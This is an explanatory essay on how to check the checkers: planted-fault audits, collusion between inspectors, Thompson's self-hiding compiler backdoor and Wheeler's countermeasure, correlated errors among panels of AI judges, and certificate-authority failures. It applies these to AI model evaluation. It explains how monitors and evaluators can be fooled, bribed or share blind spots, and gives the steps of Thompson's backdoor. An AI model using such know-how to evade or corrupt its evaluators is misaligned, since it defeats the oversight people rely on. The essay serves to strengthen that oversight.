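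Many organisations already do something like this. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Clients of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, slip in images whose quality they already know.

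Bob could still cut corners in ways that Ann's tests don't reveal, which could restart the regress. Rahman answers that a shortcut is harmless if, whatever the staff do, it leads to the same reports as proper checking. If Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them and always gets the same result, he catches thieves just as well. If a shortcut changes his reports, Ann can adjust his pay to discourage it. Bob might then find a shortcut within the shortcut, but he has only finitely many options, so the series ends.

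This depends on planted and real faults looking the same. Suppose Ann always takes the \$50 note on top of the drawer. Bob can glance at the drawer, report whether the note is missing, and collect the full \$33 without counting, which leaves him \$10 a night better off than honest work would. He passes every test but would miss a waiter who steals coins. Similarly, an airport inspector who had learned what the artificial bombs look like could miss a real one. The Robinson and Friday model avoids this problem because Friday slacking on request looks just like Friday slacking on his own initiative.

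A warning does the same damage, because if someone tells Bob which nights Ann has chosen, he again earns \$33 without counting. He therefore gains from any tip that costs him less than \$10 a night. Rahman acknowledges that Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do. A modified payment scheme removes Friday's reason to reveal the secret for free, but it can't stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman thinks a second worker would make a collusion-proof contract possible.

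Another problem with the simple contract is that if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his \$20 by reporting the mismatch. In Rahman's model such thefts shouldn't occur, because an honest monitor deters the worker from cheating. A cautious Ann would recount the till whenever Bob reported a mismatch that she hadn't caused, and pay him if he was right. She would then check some nights herself, though far fewer than all of them.

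Ann could cheat too. After a planted night she would save \$150 by denying that she had touched the till. Rahman assumes that the contract binds the owner and that her secret instructions can be verified afterwards. A note in a sealed envelope might be enough to verify them. He also describes a version with two workers in which all payments pass between the monitor and the workers. The owner then gains nothing by lying, so he concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. The economists Alchian and Demsetz gave a different answer in 1972, proposing that the monitor keep the firm's profit. Rahman objects that such a monitor would pay the workers with his own money, and so would gain by reporting that they had slacked.

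The same method could test whether an AI evaluator finds a flaw deliberately hidden in a model. The developer is best placed to build such a model, but it could also warn the evaluator or choose an easy flaw, so someone else would have to choose the flaws and keep them secret.

### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Software has a similar regress, with tools instead of people. Programmers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable that a computer can run. Anyone who reviews the source code is therefore relying on the compiler to translate it correctly. The compiler is also a program, and an earlier compiler produced it.

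Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to exploit this. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted the change, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations back in during translation. He could then delete them from the source. The clean source code would still produce a corrupted compiler, so neither reading it nor recompiling it would help.

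Thompson concluded that you can't trust code "that you did not totally create yourself". He added that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels, such as the microcode built into a processor.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler reports that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time the group recompiled it. They noticed and played with it until it broke, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what had happened. Criminals have also used tampered tools. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, by one security firm's estimate.

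For a long time many people believed that nobody could detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a reply from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. In the common case where a compiler has translated its own source code, the check goes like this:

1. Take a second compiler from a different origin and use it to translate the source code of the suspect compiler. This produces a new compiler.
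2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The new compiler from the first step will look different from the suspect, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But it should behave the same, since it follows the same source code. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 with two compilers. The executables will differ, but both will print 4. Here the output is itself a compiler, so the second step should reproduce the suspect exactly if the suspect really came from its published source. If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations and the second compiler doesn't, the results will differ.

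Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match shows that the source and the executable correspond. He also tested the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one. The check exposed the corruption.

The main assumption is that neither the second compiler nor the machine running the check corrupts this translation in the same way. The second compiler may be slow, or even malicious in other ways. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, usually without knowing which second compiler the defender will pick. The defender can choose it after the attack or write one in secret. That secrecy protects the check much as it protects Ann's choice of nights.

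Wheeler's committee asked how his method differs from the older idea of having several teams write the same program and trusting the majority result. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler answers that honest mistakes may coincide, but a self-reproducing attack takes clever programming and is extremely unlikely to appear twice by accident. He concedes that an ordinary bug shared by both compilers could pass unnoticed, and he calls a pass "more like a legal" proof than a mathematical one. His reply seems fair for deliberate tampering, which is all he claims to address.

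A pass is stronger evidence when the tools differ more. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a safe starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, built Mes on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it raised confidence only to a limited extent, because the systems shared so many components.

A perfect match shows that the source code accounts for everything in the program, so a reviewer who reads the source is reading the real program. But malicious source code would pass, so people still have to review it. The method also leaves the hardware unchecked. Wheeler thinks it could extend to chips in principle, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and chip makers often have no legal right to know everything on their chips.

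### What each stopping point assumes

An unchecked root needs some reason to be honest other than being watched. That reason might be conscience, as with Hurwicz's judges, or having nothing to gain from lying, as with Rahman's owner in the version with two workers. Such reasons can lapse without any visible change in the root's reports, for instance when a government testing body changes its director. The root also needs skill, since an honest root that can't spot a dangerous model will mislead everyone who relies on it.

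A circle of verifiers who check each other works only if they don't trade leniency. It is hard to trust two evaluators not to do this when they review each other's work and both need the same company's permission to work at all. It is easier to trust them if each would gain by exposing the other, for example when they compete for the same donors, though rivals may also find faults that aren't there.

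A check is repeatable only if someone outside has the materials, skill and motive to repeat it, using tools that don't share the flaw of the first set. Public logs and published source code supply the materials, but everyone may assume that somebody else has looked. Because of the redactions, outsiders lack the materials to repeat the checks behind METR's November findings on Anthropic, so for them METR is, in practice, a root of trust.

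## Why do several verifiers fail together?

Suppose three evaluators examine a dangerous AI model and all three clear it. They may have struck a bargain, in which the company paid them to keep quiet. They may have a shared dependence, where each needed the company's permission for its next job and softened a worrying finding without consulting the others. Or they may have a shared blind spot, where all three were honest and free to speak but used the same test, which couldn't detect the danger. These causes need different remedies. The threat of a large fine can deter a bargain, but it won't help honest evaluators find a danger they don't know their test is missing.

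### The price of a clean report

The economist Jean Tirole set out the classic model of such bargains in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports on the agent. Here is a simplified version with invented figures:

1. An owner hires a builder. The job costs the builder \$60,000 if the ground is firm and \$100,000 if it is soft. The builder knows which it is, but the owner doesn't.
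2. The owner has to offer \$100,000, because a builder who faces soft ground would refuse anything less. If the ground is firm, the builder keeps \$40,000.
3. The owner hires an inspector. Sometimes she finds proof that the ground is firm, such as a soil sample, and sometimes she finds nothing. She can hide the proof, but she can't forge it.
4. If she shows the proof, the owner pays only \$60,000. So the builder would pay her anything up to \$40,000 to say that she found nothing.
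5. The owner doesn't see this payment, and the report looks innocent because inspectors often do find nothing.

In Tirole's model, the owner prevents the bargain by paying the inspector at least as much for the proof as the builder would gain if she hid it. In this example that payment is \$40,000, so the owner spends \$100,000 in total, the same as without an inspector. Tirole's owner can recover some of the money by lowering the inspector's basic wage, but not all of it, because the inspector dislikes uncertain pay.

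An inspector needs no reward for reporting proof that the ground is soft, because the builder is happy for her to say so. But if nobody rewards her for reporting evidence, the owner tends to hear only what suits the builder. Similarly, when an AI evaluator says it found nothing alarming, it may have found nothing or it may be withholding what it found.

Rewards also go to inspectors who would have told the truth anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, showed that tolerating some corruption can therefore cost less than preventing it. Suppose an owner has 100 jobs on firm ground, the inspectors find proof on all of them, and one inspector in ten is dishonest. Rewarding everyone costs \$4 million, while tolerating the dishonest inspectors costs \$400,000. Tolerating them may be sensible when only building bills are at stake, but it would be much harder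 to defend if they were clearing dangerous AI models.

The builder could also pay the inspector not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore it if inspections are cheap and likely to turn something up, but AI evaluations are often neither. A deal not to look is probably also harder to prove, since there is no hidden soil sample to find.

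A reward for alarming findings would be risky in AI evaluation, where much of the evidence is open to interpretation and an evaluator could exaggerate it. The alternative is to make a dishonest report costly. Let $G$ be the developer's gain from a clean report, $k$ the share of that gain that reaches the verifier as money or favours, $p$ the chance that someone exposes the deal, and $L$ what the verifier then loses. The deal doesn't pay for the verifier if

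$$pL \geq kG.$$

Suppose a clean report is worth \$200 million to the developer, perhaps because it can launch a model months earlier, and the verifier's share of that, $k$, is a tenth, or \$20 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the verifier must stand to lose at least \$400 million for the expected loss to offset the gain. Few evaluators have that much to lose. METR, for comparison, recently raised about \$71 million. METR takes no company money, so its $k$ is probably far below a tenth, and it would also lose its reputation if exposed. Even so, a small organisation would find it hard to put up a large enough stake.

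The required loss changes a lot with the other numbers:

| Case | Gain $G$ | Share $k$ | Chance of exposure $p$ | Loss $L$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | \$200 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | \$400 million |
| Exposure ten times as likely | \$200 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | \$40 million |
| A tenth of the money and favours | \$200 million | 0.01 | 0.05 | \$40 million |
| Developer also avoids a \$300 million fine | \$500 million | 0.1 | 0.05 | \$1 billion |

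The last row may surprise readers who expect heavier fines on developers to strengthen oversight. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe he is willing to offer his auditor. Fines still give a developer a reason to build a safer model, but a legislature that raises them should also strengthen the checks on whoever decides whether to fine a developer.

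The same paper examines a company that can use internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. Part of the solution is to use external audits at random, so that the company doesn't pay for one every time. In the AI example, an incorruptible outsider who rechecked one report in five and caught every false one among them would raise $p$ to at least 0.2. The verifier would then need only \$100 million at stake.

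### When both inspectors might take a bribe

In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) dropped the convenient assumption that an external auditor never colludes. They asked what an owner can do if every available inspector might take a bribe.

Suppose the owner sends two inspectors at once, and both find proof that the ground is firm. If one shows it and the other hides it, the honest one gets a \$35,000 reward, and the liar gets a penalty as bad for her as losing \$90,000. The builder gains \$40,000 if both lie, so he can afford to offer each \$20,000. The table shows what one inspector gains or loses, apart from her wage.

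| | The other inspector tells the truth | The other inspector lies |
|---|---|---|
| She tells the truth | \$0 | \$35,000 |
| She lies | −\$70,000 | \$20,000 |

Each verifier does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating with each other, but each gains by betraying the other. Here the dilemma protects the owner, and it costs little because the owner pays no reward when both verifiers tell the truth.

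Kofman and Lawarrée mention that this result would weaken if the inspectors communicated or played the same game repeatedly, because repetition makes collusion more likely. AI evaluators may struggle to avoid either, because they form a small field and keep returning to the same few companies.

Sending two inspectors every time is expensive, so the owner might send the second only half of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée found that a penalty, no matter how large, can fail to make up for the skipped inspections.

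Suppose the owner chooses at random who goes first and doesn't tell either inspector her position. When the first reports finding nothing, the owner sends the second half of the time. If both always lie, then over 100 jobs each inspector goes first 50 times and second 25 times, so an inspector who arrives at a site has a one in three chance of being second. She can earn the \$35,000 only if she is second, because the first inspector has no earlier lie to expose. On average, honesty earns her about \$11,700. If the builder offers \$15,000, she earns more by taking it. He pays one or two such bribes and keeps at least \$10,000. The \$90,000 penalty has no effect because neither inspector exposes the other.

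The same rules can also lead both inspectors to be honest. If each inspector expects the other to be honest, lying for \$15,000 isn't worth a 50% chance of a \$90,000 penalty. So the condition $pL \geq kG$ can hold by a wide margin and still not prevent corruption, because $p$ depends on whether the other inspector is honest. Kofman and Lawarrée expect the corrupt outcome here, since the builder and both inspectors do better in it.

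It doesn't help if the owner always tells the second inspector that she is second. She then knows that the first inspector lied, and she asks for \$35,000 to keep quiet. But the first inspector knows that the builder will pay this, so she doesn't fear being exposed and will lie for a very small bribe. The builder bribes them both for less than \$40,000 in total.

The owner can deter bribes by only sometimes telling the second inspector that she is second, without letting the builder know when. An inspector who knows she is second is sure to collect \$35,000 if she tells the truth, and the builder can't afford to offer every inspector that much. A first inspector who takes a bribe therefore again runs a real risk of being caught. If the owner tells half of the second inspectors, Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas show that no bribe is profitable in this example once the penalty exceeds \$85,000.

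They suggested this arrangement for organisations that can't bring in outsiders, such as the US tax service, whose agents may not release tax returns outside the Treasury. AI companies' confidential evidence creates a similar difficulty. But in the model, both inspectors see the truth perfectly and can prove it, so any disagreement exposes a liar. Two AI evaluators can read the same ambiguous evidence and honestly disagree, as METR's staff found at Anthropic. Punishing whichever evaluator was in the minority would teach evaluators to agree with one another, which would defeat the purpose of having a second one.

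### Failing together without a deal

Verifiers who have never spoken to each other can still yield to the same pressure if they all depend on one company for access. Credit rating agencies that compete for the same clients are a well-known example of shared pressure. Economists have also noted that overseers often have ties to those they oversee, and Mookherjee and colleagues (2020) list prior connections between rating agencies and borrowers, company directors and chief executives, and regulators and utilities.

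Funders and staff can also lead several verifiers to miss the same problems. Even without asking for a particular result, a donor who worries mainly about biological weapons might fund three evaluators that all specialise in biology, so that none of them looks hard at hacking. Researchers who hope to work for an AI company may soften their criticism of it. Verifiers can also have ties to each other. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, helps to fund METR.

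Shared information can mislead even evaluators who are under no pressure. Evaluators sometimes rely on a developer's assurances, as METR did with OpenAI's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If three evaluators accept the same assurance and it is false, all three may clear a dangerous model, however carefully they test it. A reader who counted the three reports would then think the evidence was much stronger than it was, because all of them would rest on one company's statement.

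When verifiers fail together because they depended on the same company, without any secret deal, investigators won't find a hidden payment or an incriminating message. Someone who made a deal might also confess to it, but these verifiers may not realise that anything went wrong.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. Imagine 1,000 faults and three verifiers who each miss 100 of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, so one fault gets past everybody. Now suppose that a fifth of each verifier's misses are shared, so the same 20 faults escape all three. The remaining misses are independent and add only about half a fault:

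$$0.02 + 0.98 \times \left(\frac{0.08}{0.98}\right)^3 \approx 0.0205.$$

About 2% of faults now get through, roughly 20 times as many as before. A fourth or even a tenth verifier with the same weakness would miss the same faults. Halving the miss rate of all three verifiers would cut the figure to about 1%, if a fifth of their misses were still shared. Reducing the shared part from a fifth to a tenth would achieve nearly the same without making any verifier more accurate, and might only require giving one of them a different test or source of information.

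### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes simply because a problem is hard. This mattered to engineers in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems used N-version programming, which means running two or more separately written programs and comparing the results. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats. The case for the method depended on separate programs rarely failing on the same input.

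The experiment that David Wheeler's committee raised against his compiler check tested this. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 students at two American universities who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been heavily tested.

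Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees.

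Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. The programmers' different backgrounds didn't prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, all of the shared faults affected programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the same is true of AI evaluation, ordinary quality control would improve each evaluator but increase the share of remaining errors that evaluators have in common.

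The experiment was limited to one task, mostly inexperienced programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the method criticised it, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson did not say that the method was useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in all million tests. But few projects could afford 27 programs, and a group of three offers much less protection against a mistake that four programmers made.

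It is also very difficult to prove that separate programs are independent enough for the most dangerous uses. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. A joint failure that happens once in a billion runs is unlikely to show up in a million tests. Likewise, evaluators' record on common faults may be weak evidence of whether they would all miss a rare catastrophic one.

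### AI judges that agree when they are wrong

AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are trying N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Researchers also use panels of AI models to grade other models' answers, because people can't read every answer. A panel helps only to the extent that its models make different mistakes.

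*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

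Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Someone who chose these two as independent judges would have had almost no second opinion, and could not have learned this from public information.

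Shared errors bias a judge towards weaker models. If a judge and the model it grades would both give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company. Judges also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

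Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this favouritism in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers separately measured how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's, beyond what its accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be good. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%.

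Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. This is worrying because people are likely to rely on AI judges most when models are too capable for people to check.

More recent studies have asked how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If a panel has $n$ judges and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, a standard statistical formula gives

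$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges count as nine if there is no correlation between them, and as one if the correlation is perfect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel that checked product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. They compared five small open-weight models with six leading commercial ones, three from Google and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

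| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best member scored 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some items were ambiguous, so a judge could disagree with the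 majority for a good reason. Still, the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the result.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers couldn't establish why. Commercial models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's three Gemini models with one another. *SynthAVE*, however, found a higher correlation within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34). Using judges from several companies may therefore help somewhat, but doesn't guarantee independence.

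A less diverse panel can sometimes be more accurate. Adding the five small models to the six commercial ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the highly correlated trio of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% because each of them was so accurate. On a set of safety questions, where the commercial models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the trio 68.0%. Diversity seems to help more on questions that even the best judges often get wrong, which probably include many of the hard questions about AI risk.

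All of these numbers come from short tasks with known answers. Human evaluators investigate, ask questions and change their minds, so the error correlation of 0.56 may not apply to two evaluation organisations, but people could measure the organisations' own correlation. Hossain and colleagues recommend giving judges a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes they share. Planted faults, like the money that Ann secretly takes from the till in Rahman's example, could do the same for human evaluators. If three evaluators each missed ten of 100 planted faults, and all three missed the same two, chance would be a poor explanation, since independent misses would produce only about 0.1 such shared faults on average. The test can't reveal every shared blind spot, because whoever plants the faults has to think of them first.

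## What did the failures of web certificate authorities show?

Web browsers have relied on commercial verifiers since the 1990s, and some have failed badly. Browser makers discuss many of these failures in public, so outsiders can see what each checker missed and who eventually noticed.

When someone opens her bank's website, her browser has to establish that the computer that answers belongs to the bank. In outline, it works like this:

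1. The bank's computer sends a *certificate*, a small file that pairs the site's name with a public key (a long number with which others can check the site's digital signatures).
2. The certificate carries the signature of a *certificate authority*, a company or public body that has checked whether the applicant controls the name. It might, for instance, have asked the applicant to put a particular file on the site.
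3. The browser checks whether the signature leads back to an authority on its *root list*, the authorities that the maker of the browser or operating system has approved.
4. The bank's computer proves that it holds the secret key that matches the public one, and an encrypted connection begins.

The authority is a verifier, its certificate is an attestation, and the authorities on the list are the browser's roots of trust. The most important lists belong to Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

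In general, any authority on the list can vouch for any site. A bank that buys its certificate from a careful authority is still exposed to careless ones, because browsers would accept a certificate for the bank's name from any of them. If a list had 100 authorities, and each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of issuing a forged certificate, the chance that at least one did so in a year would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2011) wrote that hundreds of companies sold certificates under limited supervision, and could do so as long as they met the browser makers' conditions.

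### DigiNotar's clean audit

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served ordinary websites, government departments, and people who needed legally valid electronic signatures, such as notaries. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's system for managing this work met two European standards. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's network seven and a half months later.

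Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the attack on DigiNotar for the Dutch government. The intruder broke in on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that issued certificates on 1 July, and forged the first certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found some of the forgeries on 19 July, after its staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. It revoked (cancelled) the ones it found and called in a security firm. By the end of July its staff believed they had contained the problem, and the public didn't hear about it until late August.

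DigiNotar had missed a forged certificate that covered Gmail and other Google services. From 4 August, attackers used it to pose as Google, which probably let them read people's email and steal their passwords. The investigators counted 298,140 affected IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections), 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because people can share an address or use several. The investigators identified 531 forgeries in total, with names including Facebook, Skype, the CIA and the privacy service Tor, according to the interim report by Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*.

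A Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August when he asked on a Google support forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, because Google made the browser and knew which certificates its sites used. Most other sites had no such protection.

Browsers could also check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid. Until 1 September, the server returned "good" for any certificate DigiNotar had not revoked, including those it had no record of issuing. This was the prescribed response at the time. Over a month, the server returned "good" more than 650,000 times for the forged Google certificate.

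DigiNotar's security was poor. Prins found that the servers he investigated had no antivirus protection and that the public web servers ran outdated software. One user name and a weak password gave access to every machine that issued certificates. A letter from the Dutch interior minister to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), suggests how a company in this state could have passed an audit. Auditors had concentrated on management systems and needed to pay more attention to the computers themselves. They also reported only departures from the standard, so supervisors couldn't see what the auditors had tested. Government auditors found that officials had relied heavily on these reports before the break-in.

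After DigiNotar went bankrupt in September, its trustee argued in its defence that no audit had criticised the network's design. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, replied in its *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012) that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not show that the measure is adequate. The trustee also complained that Fox-IT, the firm that investigated the break-in, wasn't independent, because DigiNotar had hired it. The regulator saw no sign of bias, and added that any bias would probably have favoured DigiNotar. For the same reason, a paid verifier's criticism of a client is usually more credible than its praise.

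In a Mozilla forum post, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. Another participant said that either the standard allowed DigiNotar's weaknesses, DigiNotar hid them, or the auditor did a bad job. A former auditor replied that Mozilla lacked the expertise to find out which, and that any rival audit firm it hired would want to limit the damage to the industry. He quoted Juvenal's question about who guards the guards. Someone else proposed banning an auditor for six months after a first failure, twelve months after a second and for life after a third.

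### A log that its owner cannot quietly edit

Nobody could be sure that they had found all the forged DigiNotar certificates. The company kept its logs on machines that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out more forgeries.

Google engineers designed a remedy, *Certificate Transparency*, and published its specification in 2013. It uses public records called transparency logs. People can add entries to a log, but nobody can alter or remove one unnoticed. Each log relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint.

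Suppose a log contains four certificates, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Its operator computes a fingerprint of each, then fingerprints of pairs of fingerprints, until only one is left:

$$h_{ab} = H(h_a, h_b), \qquad h_{cd} = H(h_c, h_d), \qquad h_{abcd} = H(h_{ab}, h_{cd}).$$

This structure is a *hash tree*, and the last fingerprint is its root. (This root has nothing to do with a browser's root list.) Altering any certificate would change the root. The operator signs the root along with the date and the number of entries, and can't later deny having done so. The rest of the system works as follows:

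- **The promise.** Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to add it within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The authority puts these promises into the certificate. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
- **The inclusion proof.** To prove that $c$ is in the log, the operator supplies only $h_d$ and $h_{ab}$. Anyone who has $c$ can compute $h_c$, then $h_{cd}$, then the root, and compare the result with the signed root. For $n$ entries the proof needs about $\log_2 n$ fingerprints, so a log with a billion certificates needs about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.
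- **The consistency proof.** Suppose the log grows to eight certificates. The new root is $H(h_{abcd}, h_{efgh})$. Someone who kept the old root needs only $h_{efgh}$ to compute the new one, and a match proves that the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes may need a few more fingerprints.
- **The monitor.** Monitors are people or companies that read each new entry. A bank, or a service it hires, looks for certificates in the bank's name that the bank never ordered.

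These proofs can fail because of accidents as well as fraud. In 2021, one wrong bit in an entry of a log run by DigiCert, an American certificate authority, meant that the entries no longer matched the signed root, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates.

A log gives the owner of a name a chance to discover a forged certificate and have it revoked. It doesn't prevent forgery, because it accepts a forged certificate like any other.

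A dishonest operator could also keep two trees, showing a victim's browser one that contains a forged certificate and showing monitors one that doesn't. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency proof, so the victim and the monitors would discover the fraud only by comparing the roots they had received. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove to anyone who checked the signatures that something was wrong. Such comparisons, called "gossip", are hard to arrange without revealing which sites people visit. Chrome instead asks for promises from at least two operators and checks a sample of the promises against the logs.

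Browsers usually accept a log's promise without asking for proof that the log has kept it. Log operators are therefore verifiers too, and somebody has to watch them. This is easier than watching an auditor, because an operator that presents two conflicting histories has to sign both.

### Backdated certificates at WoSign

The logs helped expose WoSign, a Chinese authority. Authorities had to stop issuing certificates on 1 January 2016 if they used SHA-1, an ageing hash function. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists about 67 certificates that WoSign appears to have issued after the deadline and backdated to December 2015.

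Cryptographic evidence proves that WoSign backdated three of the certificates. One bore the date 20 December 2015 but contained a certificate log's signed timestamp from 18 January 2016, so WoSign must have signed it on or after that day. The evidence for most of the rest is circumstantial but strong. Staff normally issued this type of certificate on working days, yet 62 bore the date 20 December, a Sunday when Chinese offices were closed.

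WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, without telling Mozilla. Mozilla found that the purchase was complete on 1 November 2015, and that WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's only director. A site owner who kept a spare certificate from StartCom in case WoSign failed would have had much less protection than they thought.

Both companies denied the backdating and the purchase until the evidence was overwhelming. In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla cited this deception as the reason for refusing their certificates dated after 21 October 2016. Google (2016) came to a similar view and noted that Apple had too.

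WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young. In 2015 Google found that most or all of WoSign's certificates broke WoSign's own published rules, and it thought a competent auditor should have caught many of the faults. The next audit also did not mention two serious flaws in how WoSign checked applicants. One let an applicant prove control of one site and then add any other site to the order. An outsider who controlled only a personal page on the software platform GitHub obtained a certificate for github.com. WoSign suggested that the problem was "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla, however, held that WoSign should have disclosed the flaws itself.

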